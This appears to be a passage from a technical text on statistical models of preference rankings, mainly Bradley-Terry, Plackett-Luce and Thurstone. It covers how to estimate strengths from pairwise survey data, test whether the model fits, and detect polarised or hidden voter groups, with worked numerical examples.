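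Yellott (1977), in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*, proved that independent random amounts can produce the Bradley-Terry formula for pairs even when their distributions are not Gumbel. Only Gumbel distributions of equal spread produce Plackett-Luce rankings, according to the summary of his result in *Differentiable Random Partition Models* (2023). Tests on pairs alone therefore cannot confirm Plackett-Luce, because a pairwise table can fit Bradley-Terry perfectly even when Plackett-Luce is false.

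### From pairs to strengths to rankings

Dividing p_ab by p_ba cancels the total strength and leaves:

v_a / v_b = p_ab / p_ba

In the example, p_ab = 2/3 means a is twice as strong as b, and p_bc = 3/4 means b is three times as strong as c. So a is six times as strong as c, and the strengths are 6, 3 and 1. The analyst can predict that p_ac is 6/7 without asking anyone to compare a and c, and then fill in the whole table of rankings.

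With m options, m − 1 pairs are enough to recover the distribution if they link all the options, directly or through other options. For ten options, that is nine of the 45 pairs. Under single-peakedness, even all 45 would leave most of the profile undetermined.

Ouaguenouni and colleagues note that the analyst can calculate a's first-choice share without estimating the strengths, if the survey has compared a with every other option in S. The share is 1 divided by the sum of the ratios p_xa / p_ax over all options x in S, with a itself counting as 1. In this example, it is 1 / (1 + 1/2 + 1/6) = 0.6.

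With a limited sample, the choice of pairs affects precision because errors add up when two options are compared only through others. Suppose a survey of ten equally strong options collects 9,000 independent answers. If it asks about nine pairs that form a single chain, the estimated strength ratio between the two ends has a standard error of about 19%. If all nine pairs include the same option, the error for any two of the other options is about 9%. Spreading the answers over all 45 pairs lowers the error to about 6% and provides extra comparisons that can be used to test the model.

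### How much disagreement the model allows

Rank variance depends on whether voters who prefer a to b also tend to prefer a to c. Under Plackett-Luce, the covariance between these two preferences is:

p_abc(a) − p_ab p_ac = v_a / (v_a + v_b + v_c) − v_a² / [(v_a + v_b)(v_a + v_c)]

Over a common denominator, the numerator is v_a times (v_a + v_b)(v_a + v_c) − v_a(v_a + v_b + v_c). Everything in that difference cancels except v_b v_c, so the covariance is:

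v_a v_b v_c / [(v_a + v_b + v_c)(v_a + v_b)(v_a + v_c)]

For strengths 6, 3 and 1, the covariance between the outcomes of a's two pairs is 18/630, or about 0.0286. The variances for the two pairs are 2/3 × 1/3 = 0.2222 and 6/7 × 1/7 = 0.1224, so the rank variance of a is 0.2222 + 0.1224 + 2 × 0.0286 = 0.402. The table gives the results for all three options. Divisiveness is based on Borda scores with α = 0, so its maximum is 2.

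| Option | First-choice share | Average position | Rank variance | Divisiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0.6 | 1.48 | 0.402 | 1.18 |
| b | 0.3 | 1.92 | 0.510 | 1.25 |
| c | 0.1 | 2.61 | 0.439 | 1.43 |

Option b has the highest rank variance, but c has the highest divisiveness. Only one voter in seven prefers c to a, and divisiveness gives that minority's opinion of c as much weight as the majority's.

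Only the average positions among these figures follow from the pairs alone. Across all populations with the same three pairwise proportions, a's first-choice share can range from 0.52 to 0.67, and its rank variance from 0.25 to 0.54. Plackett-Luce gives a variance of 0.402. The same proportions are also consistent with single-peaked preferences on the axis b, a, c, and that assumption gives a variance of 0.25, the lowest possible value.

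We can see how restrictive the model is by dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations, which gives the correlation between preferring a to b and preferring a to c:

√(v_b v_c) / (v_a + v_b + v_c)

This correlation is always positive and below 1/2. In the two-camp population, it is 1 for a, because the same people prefer a to both rivals, and −1 for the compromise option b, so no choice of strengths can come close to either value.

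Preferences on two pairs with no option in common are uncorrelated, because in the race, whether a finishes before b depends on different random times from whether c finishes before d. If voters split evenly on both pairs, a quarter of them hold each combination of preferences. The model therefore cannot be used to find out whether two such disputes divide a population along the same line, because it assumes that they do not.

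*Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* (Fang, Han and colleagues, 2026) cites proofs that, among all pairwise tables with the same average score for each option, the Bradley-Terry table has the highest total entropy, a measure of randomness. It therefore adds as little as possible to the information in the average scores. This supports using Bradley-Terry as a default when little is known about the voters, but it gives little reason to trust the model on polarisation, because the model leaves out structure such as organised camps.

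Once the strengths are known, the analyst can calculate even measures that require complete rankings. In the example, the best single representative ranking is a-b-c, which is an average of 0.73 swaps from the voters' rankings. Adding b-a-c as a second representative reduces the average to 0.39, so the k-Kemeny polarisation index is 0.22, compared with 0.56 for a population in which all six rankings are equally common. Ten options have more than 3.6 million possible rankings, but a computer can simulate a large sample of voters by adding Gumbel noise to the logarithms of the strengths and sorting the options by the results.

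### Estimating strengths from a real survey

In a real survey, different pairs usually imply slightly different strengths. Suppose 100 people answer each question, and a beats b by 60 to 40, b beats c by 70 to 30, and a beats c by 85 to 15. By the first two results, a is 3.5 times as strong as c, but by the third, it is 5.7 times as strong. The first-choice share of a is 51%, 54% or 63%, depending on which two results we use.

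*Maximum likelihood* estimation uses all three. It finds the strengths that would have made the actual answers most probable. If w_ab is the number of people who chose a over b, the logarithm of that probability is:

sum over all ordered pairs a, b of w_ab [ln v_a − ln(v_a + v_b)]

At the maximum, each option's expected number of wins equals its actual number. Hunter describes a simple method for finding this point, which goes back to Zermelo. It starts with any positive strengths and repeatedly replaces each one with:

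new v_a = (wins of a) / [sum over rivals b of N_ab / (v_a + v_b)]

Here N_ab is the number of people who compared a and b. In the example, a has 145 wins, b has 110 and c has 45. If every strength starts at 1, the first round gives 1.45, 1.10 and 0.45. Further rounds converge to strengths in the ratio of about 4.6 to 2.7 to 1. These give fitted proportions of 63% for a over b, 73% for b over c and 82% for a over c, and first-choice shares of 55% for a, 33% for b and 12% for c.

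The method needs a *connected* set of comparisons, meaning that the pairs link every option to every other, directly or through other options. If a survey compares park ideas only with each other and bus ideas only with each other, no amount of data can show how strong the park ideas are relative to the bus ideas, as *Generalized Results for the Existence and Consistency of the MLE* (2021) points out. Asking people to compare at least one park idea with a bus idea solves this problem.

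Lester Ford showed in 1957 that a unique estimate exists when, however we divide the options into two groups, each group has at least one win over the other. Comparisons can connect all the options and still fail this condition. If every parks idea beat every bus idea each time anyone compared them, the likelihood would keep rising as we raised the strengths assigned to the parks ideas, and no finite estimate would exist. Hunter had this problem when he fitted the Plackett-Luce model to the 36 NASCAR races of 2002. He had to drop four of the 87 drivers because they had finished last in every race they entered.

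A surveyor can keep such options by adding a small penalty for extreme strengths or using a Bayesian prior, as Fang and colleagues describe. The surveyor can also accept that some preferences may be unanimous. *A Canon of Probabilistic Rationality* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) proves that when Luce's axiom allows shares of zero, it holds exactly when people choose only from the best available tier and choose at random, in a consistent way, within that tier. The choice of remedy usually has little effect on measured disagreement about an option that almost nobody chose, because one-sided pairs add little to rank variance. Divisiveness with α = 0 is more sensitive to the choice.

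Hunter also covers two extensions that suit opinion surveys. One adds a parameter for ties, which could account for respondents who click "can't decide". The other, designed for home advantage in sport, could correct for a tendency to choose whichever option appears first.

### What breaking rankings into pairs costs

Some respondents may rank several options instead of comparing two. The Plackett-Luce model can combine both kinds of answers, because the probability of a ranking of a few options does not depend on which other options were on the list. As *Hierarchical Partial-Order Models for Ranking* (2026) explains, the analyst need not know whether a person ranked only those few or ranked everything and the other options were later removed.

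A common shortcut is to break each ranking into pairs, so that a-b-c becomes a over b, a over c and b over c, and to fit the Bradley-Terry model as if different people had given the three answers. But answers taken from the same ranking are not independent. With three equally strong options, each pair splits evenly, so assuming independence gives a probability of 1/4 that a beats both b and c, when the true probability is 1/3.

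Han and Xu prove that, under fairly general conditions, the shortcut's estimates nevertheless approach the correct strengths as the data grow. This happens because the shortcut matches each option's expected average position to its actual average position, and average positions depend only on pairs. In their simulations, the estimates were only slightly less precise than those based on the full rankings. For ten equally strong options that everyone ranks, the standard error is about 7% larger.

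The more serious mistake is to trust the standard errors that ordinary Bradley-Terry software reports. The software treats one ranking of ten options as 45 independent answers, which makes its standard errors too small by a factor of 1.9 when the options have equal strengths. Han and Xu give a corrected formula, which contains the same covariances as rank variance. For rankings of eight options, it takes 720 times less computation than the corresponding formula for the full likelihood. A surveyor faces a similar problem when each person answers several pairwise questions, and can deal with it by resampling whole respondents instead of individual answers.

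Breaking rankings into pairs also discards the links between each voter's answers, so the analyst should keep the original rankings.

### How many numbers each assumption leaves unknown

Plackett-Luce is a much stronger assumption than single-peakedness. With ten options, a Plackett-Luce profile has only nine free numbers, which leaves 36 of the 45 pairwise proportions to test the model.

Having so few unknowns helps in a small sample, even if the model is somewhat wrong. *Generalized Engression Models* (2026) reports simulations with four options whose strengths depended on characteristics of the respondents. With 500 observations, a Plackett-Luce model that described this dependence too simply was more accurate than a flexible method. The two were close with 2,000, and the flexible method was better with 10,000.

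| What the analyst describes | Free numbers, 4 options | Free numbers, 10 options |
|---|---|---|
| Any preference profile | 23 | 3,628,799 |
| Plurality matrix | 17 | 4,097 |
| Single-peaked profile on a known axis | 7 | 511 |
| Pairwise proportions | 6 | 45 |
| Plackett-Luce profile | 3 | 9 |

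## Testing whether the Plackett-Luce model holds

An analyst can use pairwise proportions to reject the Plackett-Luce model, but not to confirm it. For any three options, the model makes an exact prediction about the pairwise proportions, which an ordinary pairwise survey can check. But populations with very different first choices can all satisfy that prediction, so an analyst who wants to rely on the model also needs data on what some voters choose from three or more options.

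### The triple-product condition

Under Plackett-Luce, p_ab / p_ba equals v_a / v_b. If we multiply these ratios around a loop of three options, the strengths cancel:

(p_ab / p_ba) × (p_bc / p_cb) × (p_ca / p_ac) = (v_a / v_b) × (v_b / v_c) × (v_c / v_a) = 1

Therefore:

p_ab p_bc p_ca = p_ba p_cb p_ac

*The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) gives an intuitive reading of this condition. Suppose we ask three people to each compare a different pair of the options a, b and c. The left side is the probability that their answers form the cycle a over b, b over c, c over a, and the right side is the probability of the opposite cycle. The model allows such cycles among different people's answers, but makes both directions equally likely.

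If every set of three options satisfies the condition and no pair is unanimous, some set of strengths fits the whole table. To find it, choose any option r, give it a strength of 1, and give every other option x the strength p_xr / p_rx. For any two options a and b, the condition for a, b and r then gives:

p_ab / p_ba = (p_ar / p_ra) × (p_rb / p_br) = v_a / v_b

This is the Bradley-Terry formula. The argument uses only the sets of three that contain r, so with ten options the analyst needs to check 36 sets instead of all 120.

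Suppose that p_ab = 0.4, p_bc = 0.6 and p_ca = 0.4. Then p_ab × p_bc × p_ca = 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.096, while p_ba × p_cb × p_ac = 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 0.144. The products differ, so no Plackett-Luce strengths can produce these proportions. Under the model, the first two proportions imply that a and c are equally strong, but 60% of voters prefer a to c. There is no majority cycle, because b beats both of the others and a beats c. Smeulders's three-option population has exactly these proportions. Its pairwise table passed the test for single-peakedness although the population is not single-peaked, but the same table is enough to rule out Plackett-Luce.

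### Allowing for sampling error

Even if the model is true, the two products will rarely be equal in a sample, but the logarithm of their ratio should be close to zero. If different people answer each question, the squared standard error of this logarithm is the sum of 1 / [N p(1 − p)] over the three pairs, where N is the number of answers for the pair.

In the example, the logarithm is ln(0.096 / 0.144) = −0.41. With 100 answers per question, the standard error is 0.35, so chance could easily explain the difference. With 1,000 answers, the standard error is 0.11, and the difference is 3.6 standard errors. A survey would need about 600 answers per question to have an 80% chance of detecting this failure at the 5% significance level.

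With many options, some sets of three will appear to violate the model by chance, so testing them together is better. The analyst fits the Bradley-Terry model, divides each squared gap between the actual and fitted proportions by the proportion's sampling variance, and adds up the results. If the model is true and there are plenty of answers per pair, the total follows a chi-squared distribution. Its degrees of freedom are the number of pairs in the survey minus (m − 1), which is 45 − 9 = 36 for ten options and all 45 pairs. With few answers per pair, the analyst can use simulated surveys instead of the chi-squared distribution, as in the test for single-peakedness.

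The Plackett-Luce model can be tested only if the pairs in the survey form a loop. When nine pairs link ten options in a chain, some set of strengths fits any results perfectly. Singh and Davidov (2026), in *Testing for lack of fit in paired comparison data*, prove this for a related model with numerical outcomes. Under Plackett-Luce, the odds of choosing each option over the next must multiply to 1 around a loop of any length, so a survey that compares a with b, b with c, c with d and d with a gives one condition to test. Singh and Davidov's statement that their tests can detect a failure only among three options compared in all three pairs is therefore too restrictive.

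### Formal tests and their sample sizes

An older test, introduced by Kendall and Smith in 1940, counts majority cycles, so it would not detect the problem in the example above. Singh and Davidov simulated 30 options with ten comparisons per pair and cyclical preferences among a few of the options. The Kendall-Smith test detected the problem in 8% of simulations, while a test based on all the gaps between actual and fitted results detected it in 82%.

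Including pairs with few comparisons can make the newer test less likely to detect a failure of the model. In another simulation, most pairs had only two or three comparisons, and the model failed among pairs with many more. The test detected the failure 11% of the time when it used every pair and 68% when it used only pairs with at least ten comparisons. Singh and Davidov give a version for yes-or-no choices that worked in preliminary experiments, but they consider finding a fully satisfactory version an open problem.

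Makur and Singh (2024), in *Minimax Hypothesis Testing for the Bradley-Terry-Luce Model*, calculated the smallest deviation from the model that any test can detect. They measure deviation roughly as the root-mean-square gap between the true proportions and those of the nearest Bradley-Terry model. With m options and k answers for every pair, the smallest detectable deviation is proportional to 1/√(mk), so quadrupling either m or k would halve it. More options help because the evidence accumulates across pairs.

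Their test needs at least two answers per pair because it has to estimate the square of each proportion, p_ab², which is the probability that two separate answers both favour a over b. A survey that covers every pair, with k answers for each order of presentation, needs m(m − 1)k answers. If the survey picks pairs at random, a number proportional to km log m is enough. These results show how the requirement grows but not the constants, so a surveyor planning a real study would still need to simulate it.

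### Results from real comparisons

In *Hypothesis Testing for Generalized Thurstone Models*, Makur and Singh (2025) applied a similar test to people's choices between language models' answers. They repeatedly split the data at random into two halves, estimated strengths from one half and tested the fit on the other. The test rejected Bradley-Terry in about 10% of splits for small groups of the most frequently compared models, and in about 60% for 21 models. It treats "x shown first, y second" and the reverse as separate questions, so a preference for whichever answer appears first would also count as evidence against Bradley-Terry.

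Singh and Davidov rejected their numerical version of the model for all nine NBA seasons they studied, with p-values below 0.001 in eight of them. Results from basketball may not carry over to policy options, but they suggest that an analyst with enough data should expect to reject a model this exact. How far the data depart from the model then matters more than the p-value.

The gaps can be large when people have different tastes. Si (2026), in *Is Complexity the Problem?*, discusses an experiment in which 84% of choices favoured KitKat over M&M's, 58% favoured M&M's over fruit snacks, and 61% favoured KitKat over fruit snacks. Bradley-Terry would predict 88% for the last pair. Si shows that a population with fixed rankings could produce these figures:

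| Ranking | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| KitKat, M&M's, fruit snacks | 58% |
| Fruit snacks, KitKat, M&M's | 23% |
| Fruit snacks, M&M's, KitKat | 16% |
| KitKat, fruit snacks, M&M's | 3% |

KitKat has a big lead over M&M's because most people who like chocolate prefer it, but people who prefer fruit still choose fruit snacks over KitKat. Another possible explanation is that some pairs are harder to compare, which would make people's answers less consistent. Si found that differences in taste alone explained the data well, both in this experiment and in one on image similarity. A failed test may therefore indicate the kind of divided population the analyst is looking for.

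### Why a table that passes is not proof

The two-camp population passes the test because both products are 1/8 for every set of three. The analyst therefore cannot tell from the table that the population is not the uniform one that Plackett-Luce implies.

The way a survey selects pairs can also produce a misleading pass. *Statistical Inference for Incomplete Ranking Data* (Ahmadi Fahandar, Hüllermeier and Couso, 2017) gives an example with strengths of 14, 5 and 1, in which the data record only each voter's preference between their own top two options. This could happen if a website asked people to choose between two finalists they had already picked.

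| | Comparing every pair | Comparing each voter's top two |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer a to b | 74% | 71% |
| Prefer a to c | 93% | 76% |
| Prefer b to c | 83% | 56% |
| Implied first-choice share of a | 70% | 58% |
| Implied first-choice share of b | 25% | 23% |
| Implied first-choice share of c | 5% | 18% |

The distorted proportions still fit a Plackett-Luce model, with strengths in the ratio 3.17 to 1.27 to 1, although the paper says they no longer do. Weak options look stronger because they appear in the data only when a voter likes them unusually well. The triple-product condition can't reveal this distortion, so the analyst has to know how the survey chose its pairs.

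### Yellott's theorem

The random-value version of the model gives a third reason for caution. In this version, each voter's value for an option is a common amount plus a random amount. With the common amounts fixed, whether a voter prefers a to b depends only on the difference between the two random amounts. If the random amounts have Gumbel distributions, their difference follows a logistic curve, which gives the Bradley-Terry formula. Other distributions can produce exactly the same distribution of differences, and therefore the same pairwise probabilities.

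The simplest example is a Gumbel distribution reversed so that its long tail is on the left. This model builds each ranking from the bottom up, drawing the last option with probability proportional to 1/v. The probability that b is below a is (1/v_b) / (1/v_a + 1/v_b), which equals v_a / (v_a + v_b). The pairwise proportions are therefore the same as under Plackett-Luce, but the proportions of first choices are different.

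The bottom-up model is an example of a result John Yellott proved in *The relationship between Luce's Choice Axiom, Thurstone's Theory of Comparative Judgment*. If the random amounts are independent and have the same distribution for every option, Luce's axiom requires that distribution to be Gumbel when there are three or more options, but not when there are only two.

Hamilton and colleagues note that Yellott also justified the axiom by considering larger menus. Suppose a bakery that sells one cake, one pie and one tart puts out ten of each, and customers value every item separately. We might expect the share of customers who choose a pie to stay the same. With Gumbel amounts it does, because the best of ten is also Gumbel with the same spread, and is higher by ln 10 for all three kinds of pastry. With normally distributed amounts, the best of ten varies less than a single one, so the most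 popular kind gains customers.

### Thurstone's model

The psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed normally distributed amounts in 1927. As *Optimal Pairwise Comparison Procedures for Subjective Evaluation* (2025) sets out, his model gives:

p_ab = Φ((μ_a − μ_b) / √(σ_a² + σ_b²))

Here μ_a is the average value of a, σ_a is the spread of its values across voters, and Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. In the simplest version, every option has the same spread and the values of different options are independent. The pairwise comparisons then determine the whole distribution of rankings, as they do under Plackett-Luce.

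The table compares the two models and the bottom-up model, using proportions of 2/3 for a over b and 3/4 for b over c, which correspond to strengths of 6, 3 and 1 for a, b and c.

| | Prefer a to c | a first | b first | c first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 85.7% | 60.0% | 30.0% | 10.0% |
| Thurstone | 86.5% | 62.1% | 30.4% | 7.5% |
| Bottom-up model | 85.7% | 63.5% | 30.6% | 6.0% |

Hamilton and colleagues observe that Bradley-Terry and Thurstone fits are usually very similar. In this example, a survey would need about 15,000 answers to each of the three pairwise questions before the difference between the models reached two standard errors. If the pairwise proportions were already known accurately, about 570 answers to a single three-way question would be enough, because the models' predictions differ more for c's first-choice share than for the pairwise proportions.

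The choice between these two models modestly affects measured disagreement. The rank variance of c is 0.44 under Plackett-Luce and 0.39 under Thurstone. A population divided into camps can differ far more from both models.

### Asking about three options

The direct test compares the odds between two options in a pair with their odds in a larger set. If the Plackett-Luce model holds, then:

p_abc(a) / p_abc(b) = p_ab / p_ba

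Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call this property *odds independence* and note that it is equivalent to Luce's axiom when every option has a positive share. Economists usually call it the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, a name that social choice theorists also use for a different condition, from Kenneth Arrow.

Suppose that 1,000 people choose between a and b, and 600 choose a. Another 1,000 people choose among a, b and c, and the counts are 380, 320 and 300. The odds for a over b are 1.5 in the pair but only 1.19 in the set of three. The logarithm of the ratio between these odds is ln(1.5 / 1.1875) = 0.234. Its standard error is the square root of the sum of the reciprocals of the four counts:

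√(1/600 + 1/400 + 1/380 + 1/320) = 0.100

The difference is 2.3 standard errors, which is fairly strong evidence against Plackett-Luce. If the true odds differ by this much, the surveyor needs about 1,400 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

Plackett-Luce fails here because it requires people who put c first to prefer a to b at the same rate as everyone else. Of the 60% who prefer a to b, 38 percentage points put a first among the three, so the other 22 must put c first. This means that 73% of c's supporters prefer a to b, compared with 54% of everyone else.

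Larger failures are much easier to detect. In the two-camp population, nobody chooses the compromise option from the full set, but Plackett-Luce predicts that a third of voters will. If the model held, the probability that none of 20 voters chose the compromise would be about 0.0003, so 20 answers would be enough to make the model very hard to believe.

Linked answers about pairs can also test the model without a three-way question, because they supply the first-choice share p_abc(a). They also show whether answers to two pairs with no option in common are independent, as Plackett-Luce requires. Suppose half of respondents prefer a to b and half prefer c to d. The model then predicts that a quarter hold both preferences. If 40% do, the two disputes divide people along similar lines, and the surveyor has a reason to reject the model.

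### Evidence from choice experiments

Experiments have found many failures of independence. *Fundamental Limits of Testing the Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives in Discrete Choice* (Seshadri and Ugander, 2020) lists three well-known kinds. In the *compromise effect*, an option gains support when a new option makes it look moderate. In *asymmetric dominance*, adding an option that is clearly worse than option a, but not clearly worse than option b, draws people towards a. In the *similarity effect*, a new option takes most of its support from options that resemble it.

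The first two effects can be a more serious problem for measuring disagreement. If every voter has a fixed ranking, adding an option can never increase a's share, because nobody who preferred b to a would now choose a. If a's share rises by more than sampling error could explain, no preference profile fits the answers, Plackett-Luce or otherwise. The similarity effect is compatible with fixed rankings.

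These experiments do not show how often independence would fail in an ordinary survey. According to Seshadri and Ugander, most of them used three options and only two sets, and the different effects can push shares in opposite directions, so results for a longer list are hard to predict. An experiment reported in *Theoretical and empirical comparison of Luce's choice model and logistic Thurstone model* (1978) found substantial departures from Luce's choice model but no significant departures from a Thurstone model. However, it had only two participants, who judged the loudness of sounds.

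Published claims that a dataset passed a test of independence also deserve caution. Most of the standard tests in economics, developed since 1977, estimate the strengths with and without one of the options and check whether the estimates change. Seshadri and Ugander cite simulations in which these tests often rejected data that satisfied independence, even in very large samples, and often accepted data that violated it.

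### Limits on testing many sets

Ten options form 968 sets of three or more, and independence could fail in any of them. Seshadri and Ugander prove that the number of answers needed to detect every failure of a given size grows exponentially with the number of options. For pairs alone, the minimum they derive is only proportional to the number of options, which agrees with Makur and Singh's result for surveys that cover every pair.

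The difference arises because the model could fail on just one set. Apart from a factor that depends on how the sets overlap, the minimum grows with the square root of the total size of all the sets. For ten options, this square root is about 9 for the pairs, 21 for the pairs and sets of three together, and 71 for all sets. For 20 options, it is about 19 for the pairs and 3,200 for all sets.

An analyst rarely needs to test every set. The rank variance of one option among ten depends only on the pairwise comparisons and the sum of the option's shares in the 36 sets of three that contain it. The surveyor can show each respondent one of these sets at random and compare the overall share who choose the option with the average that Plackett-Luce predicts. With 1,000 respondents, the standard error of the observed share is at most 1.6 percentage points, although each set gets only about 28 answers.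 Any failures in individual sets that cancel out in this average also cancel out in the rank variance.

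## How conclusions go wrong when the assumed structure is false

An analyst who assumes that preferences are single-peaked or follow Plackett-Luce can calculate the first-choice shares that a pairwise survey leaves out. The results usually look plausible even when the assumption is false, so the analyst needs to know which mistakes each assumption tends to produce and how large they can be.

### One table, four readings

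Suppose survey respondents split evenly on every pair of three options. These results pass the pairwise tests for both single-peaked and Plackett-Luce preferences. The rank variance of each option is then twice its first-choice share. If a share x of voters rank a first, the two variance terms for a are 1/4 each and the covariance is x − 1/4, so the rank variance is 1/4 + 1/4 + 2(x − 1/4) = 2x.

| Assumption | First-choice shares of a, b, c | Rank variances of a, b, c |
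|---|---|---|
| Plackett-Luce | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 2/3, 2/3, 2/3 |
| Single-peaked, a in the middle | 0, 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 1, 1 |
| Single-peaked, b in the middle | 1/2, 0, 1/2 | 1, 0, 1 |
| Single-peaked, c in the middle | 1/2, 1/2, 0 | 1, 1, 0 |

Under Plackett-Luce, this table implies that every ranking is equally common. Under single-peakedness, it implies two opposed camps that both rank the middle option second. An analyst who assumes b is in the middle would therefore recommend it as a compromise, while one who assumes a is in the middle would conclude from the same answers that half the population ranks b first and the other half ranks it last.

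The choice between these verdicts does not depend on the data, so a larger sample would not help. Saravanan and colleagues prove for a single question that when two explanations predict the same anonymous answers, any test that uses only those answers must be wrong at least half the time under one of them. The same reasoning applies to a whole table.

The true first-choice share of each option could be anything from 0 to 1/2. The Plackett-Luce estimate of 1/3 can therefore be wrong by at most 1/3, while an estimate from the wrong axis can be wrong by 1/2. Plackett-Luce is safer if the analyst has to guess, but its estimate would never show two camps, even when they exist.

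The assumption matters much less when majorities are large. If 90% of voters prefer a to b and 90% prefer a to c, then a's first-choice share must be between 80% and 90%, whatever the structure of preferences. The risk of a wrong conclusion is therefore greatest when opinion is evenly divided, which is also when people are most likely to want to measure disagreement.

### Similar options

In 1960 the economist Gérard Debreu gave a counterexample to Luce's choice axiom. He used recordings of classical music, which later authors replaced with a car, a red bus and a blue bus. Half the voters rank the car first and half rank it last. Nobody cares much about the colour, so each half divides evenly over which bus they prefer.

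| Ranking | Share of voters |
|---|---|
| Car, red bus, blue bus | 25% |
| Car, blue bus, red bus | 25% |
| Red bus, blue bus, car | 25% |
| Blue bus, red bus, car | 25% |

Every pair splits evenly, so Plackett-Luce predicts that each option is the first choice of a third of voters. The true shares are 1/2 for the car and 1/4 for each bus. The rank variance is 1 for the car and 1/2 for each bus, but Plackett-Luce gives 2/3 for all three. It therefore fails to show that voters are divided over the car, which half rank first and half rank last. The formal example by Ouaguenouni and colleagues uses the same population.

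The error grows with the number of similar options. Suppose there are nine colours of bus, half the voters rank the car first and half rank it last, and both groups order the buses at random. Plackett-Luce now estimates the car's first-choice share at 10% instead of 50%. It estimates the variance of the car's rank at 8.25, while the true value is 20.25, the highest possible with ten options. Surveys that let participants add their own ideas could easily have this problem, because several people may submit the same idea in slightly different words.

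The triple-product test misses the problem only because voters split evenly between the two buses. If 70% preferred red to blue in both halves of the population, the two products would be 0.5 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.175 and 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.075, and a survey of reasonable size would reject the model. But we would expect people to split most evenly between near-duplicates, so someone who knows the subject should check the list of options for them before fitting the model.

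### Hidden groups

The Plackett-Luce model may hold within each of several groups but not in the population as a whole. Suppose half the population has strengths of 9, 3 and 1 for a, b and c, and the other half has strengths of 1, 3 and 9. In the first group, 3/4 of voters prefer a to b, and in the second 1/4 do, so the population splits evenly on this pair, as it does on the other two. The first-choice share of a is the average of 9/13 and 1/13, which is 5/13, and the shares of b and c are 3/13 and 5/13.

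Suppose each group's favourite is t times as strong as b, and b is t times as strong as the remaining option. Changing t makes the groups more or less opposed without changing the pairwise table.

| t | First-choice share of a | First-choice share of b | First-choice share of c | Rank variance of b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% | 0.67 |
| 3 | 38.5% | 23.1% | 38.5% | 0.46 |
| 9 | 45.1% | 9.9% | 45.1% | 0.20 |
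| 100 | 49.5% | 1.0% | 49.5% | 0.02 |

The first row is the uniform population, and the last is almost the two-camp population. An analyst who fits a single Plackett-Luce model to any of these populations will report the first row.

Pairwise results also don't show whether two options have the same supporters. Suppose a, b and c have strengths 3, 1 and 3 in one group and 1, 3 and 1 in the other. People who like a now tend to like c too, whereas in the previous example they tended to dislike it. Every pair still splits evenly, but b's first-choice share rises from 23% to 37%. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) gives a general version of this example for any number of options.

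Groups of unequal size usually break the triple-product condition, but sometimes only slightly. Suppose 70% of voters have strengths of 9, 3 and 1 for a, b and c, and the other 30% have strengths of 1, 3 and 9. Then 60% prefer a to b, 60% prefer b to c and 66% prefer a to c. The two products are 0.122 and 0.106. A survey would need about 4,600 answers to each question to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. With far fewer answers, the model would appear to fit, and the analyst would obtain the estimates below.

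| Option | True first-choice share | Plackett-Luce estimate | True rank variance | Plackett-Luce estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 51% | 46% | 0.69 | 0.59 |
| b | 23% | 32% | 0.46 | 0.64 |
| c | 26% | 22% | 0.72 | 0.64 |

Plackett-Luce makes b look as contested as c, when b is the least contested option and c the most. These errors are larger than those from choosing Plackett-Luce over another model that Yellott's theorem covers. In the earlier example, that choice changed first-choice shares by only a few percentage points.

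Even when the population contains groups, the fitted model still reproduces each option's average position if the survey asks about every pair equally often. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) makes a related point about training language models on people's choices between two answers. Developers commonly assume that everyone shares one set of scores for the answers. When people's scores differ, the result of training follows the Borda order, which ranks answers by their average share of wins.

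The same paper notes that anonymous pairwise choices cannot reveal the average score across people, because they don't show how strongly each group feels. For example, 60% of choices may favour a over b because everyone chooses a with probability 0.6, or because half the people choose a with probability 0.99 and the other half with probability 0.21. If scores are the logarithms of strengths, a's average lead over b is 0.41 in the first case and 1.64 in the second.

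### Whether the data can reveal the groups

An analyst who suspects hidden groups can fit a *mixture* of Plackett-Luce models, with separate strengths for each group and an unknown share of voters in each. This works only if the mixture is *identifiable*, meaning that no two sets of strengths and shares predict the same data unless they differ only in how the groups are labeled.

Short lists of options cause trouble because they can have more unknowns than pairwise proportions. With four options, two groups have three strength ratios each, and the size of one group is a seventh unknown, but there are only six pairwise proportions. With five options, there are nine unknowns and ten proportions.

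Zhang and colleagues prove that with five or more options, the pairwise proportions determine two groups in nearly all cases. They write the proportions as polynomial equations and use computer algebra to check one numerical example with five options. A theorem from algebraic geometry extends the conclusion to all other cases except a set of measure zero, which randomly chosen strengths and group sizes have zero probability of falling in. They then extend the proof to more options by adding one at a time.

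This result is surprising because the answers are anonymous and each is about a single pair, but it is less useful for measuring polarisation than it sounds. The exceptions include every case of two equal groups with opposite strengths, such as the examples above. Zhang and colleagues consider it reasonable to assume that such cases do not arise in practice, but researchers studying polarisation are mainly looking for populations divided into two roughly equal and opposed groups.

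Populations close to an exception also cause problems in finite samples. If two opposed groups make up 51% and 49% of voters, every pairwise proportion is within one percentage point of 50%, however strongly the groups disagree. With 1,000 answers per question, the standard error of each proportion is 1.6 percentage points. Zhang and colleagues assume that the exact proportions are known, so their theorem doesn't cover this problem.

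Asking for choices from larger sets helps, but how much depends on whether the analyst knows the relative sizes of the groups. In *Learning a Mixture of Two Multinomial Logits*, Chierichetti, Kumar and Tomkins (2018) show that for two groups of equal size, choices from pairs and sets of three are enough for any number of options, but pairs alone are not. Zhao and Xia (2019) prove in *Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models from Structured Partial Orders* that pairs and sets of three can still be insufficient if the group sizes are unknown. Adding choices from sets of four solves the problem for two groups and at least four options. So does asking people to rank sets of four, or to rank their top three options from the full list.

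*Learning Mixtures of Plackett-Luce Models* (Zhao, Piech and Xia, 2016) proves that complete rankings identify two groups when there are four or more options, but not when there are three.

| Anonymous data | Do they determine two Plackett-Luce groups? | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs, at least five options | In nearly all cases, but not for equal and opposed groups | Zhang and colleagues |
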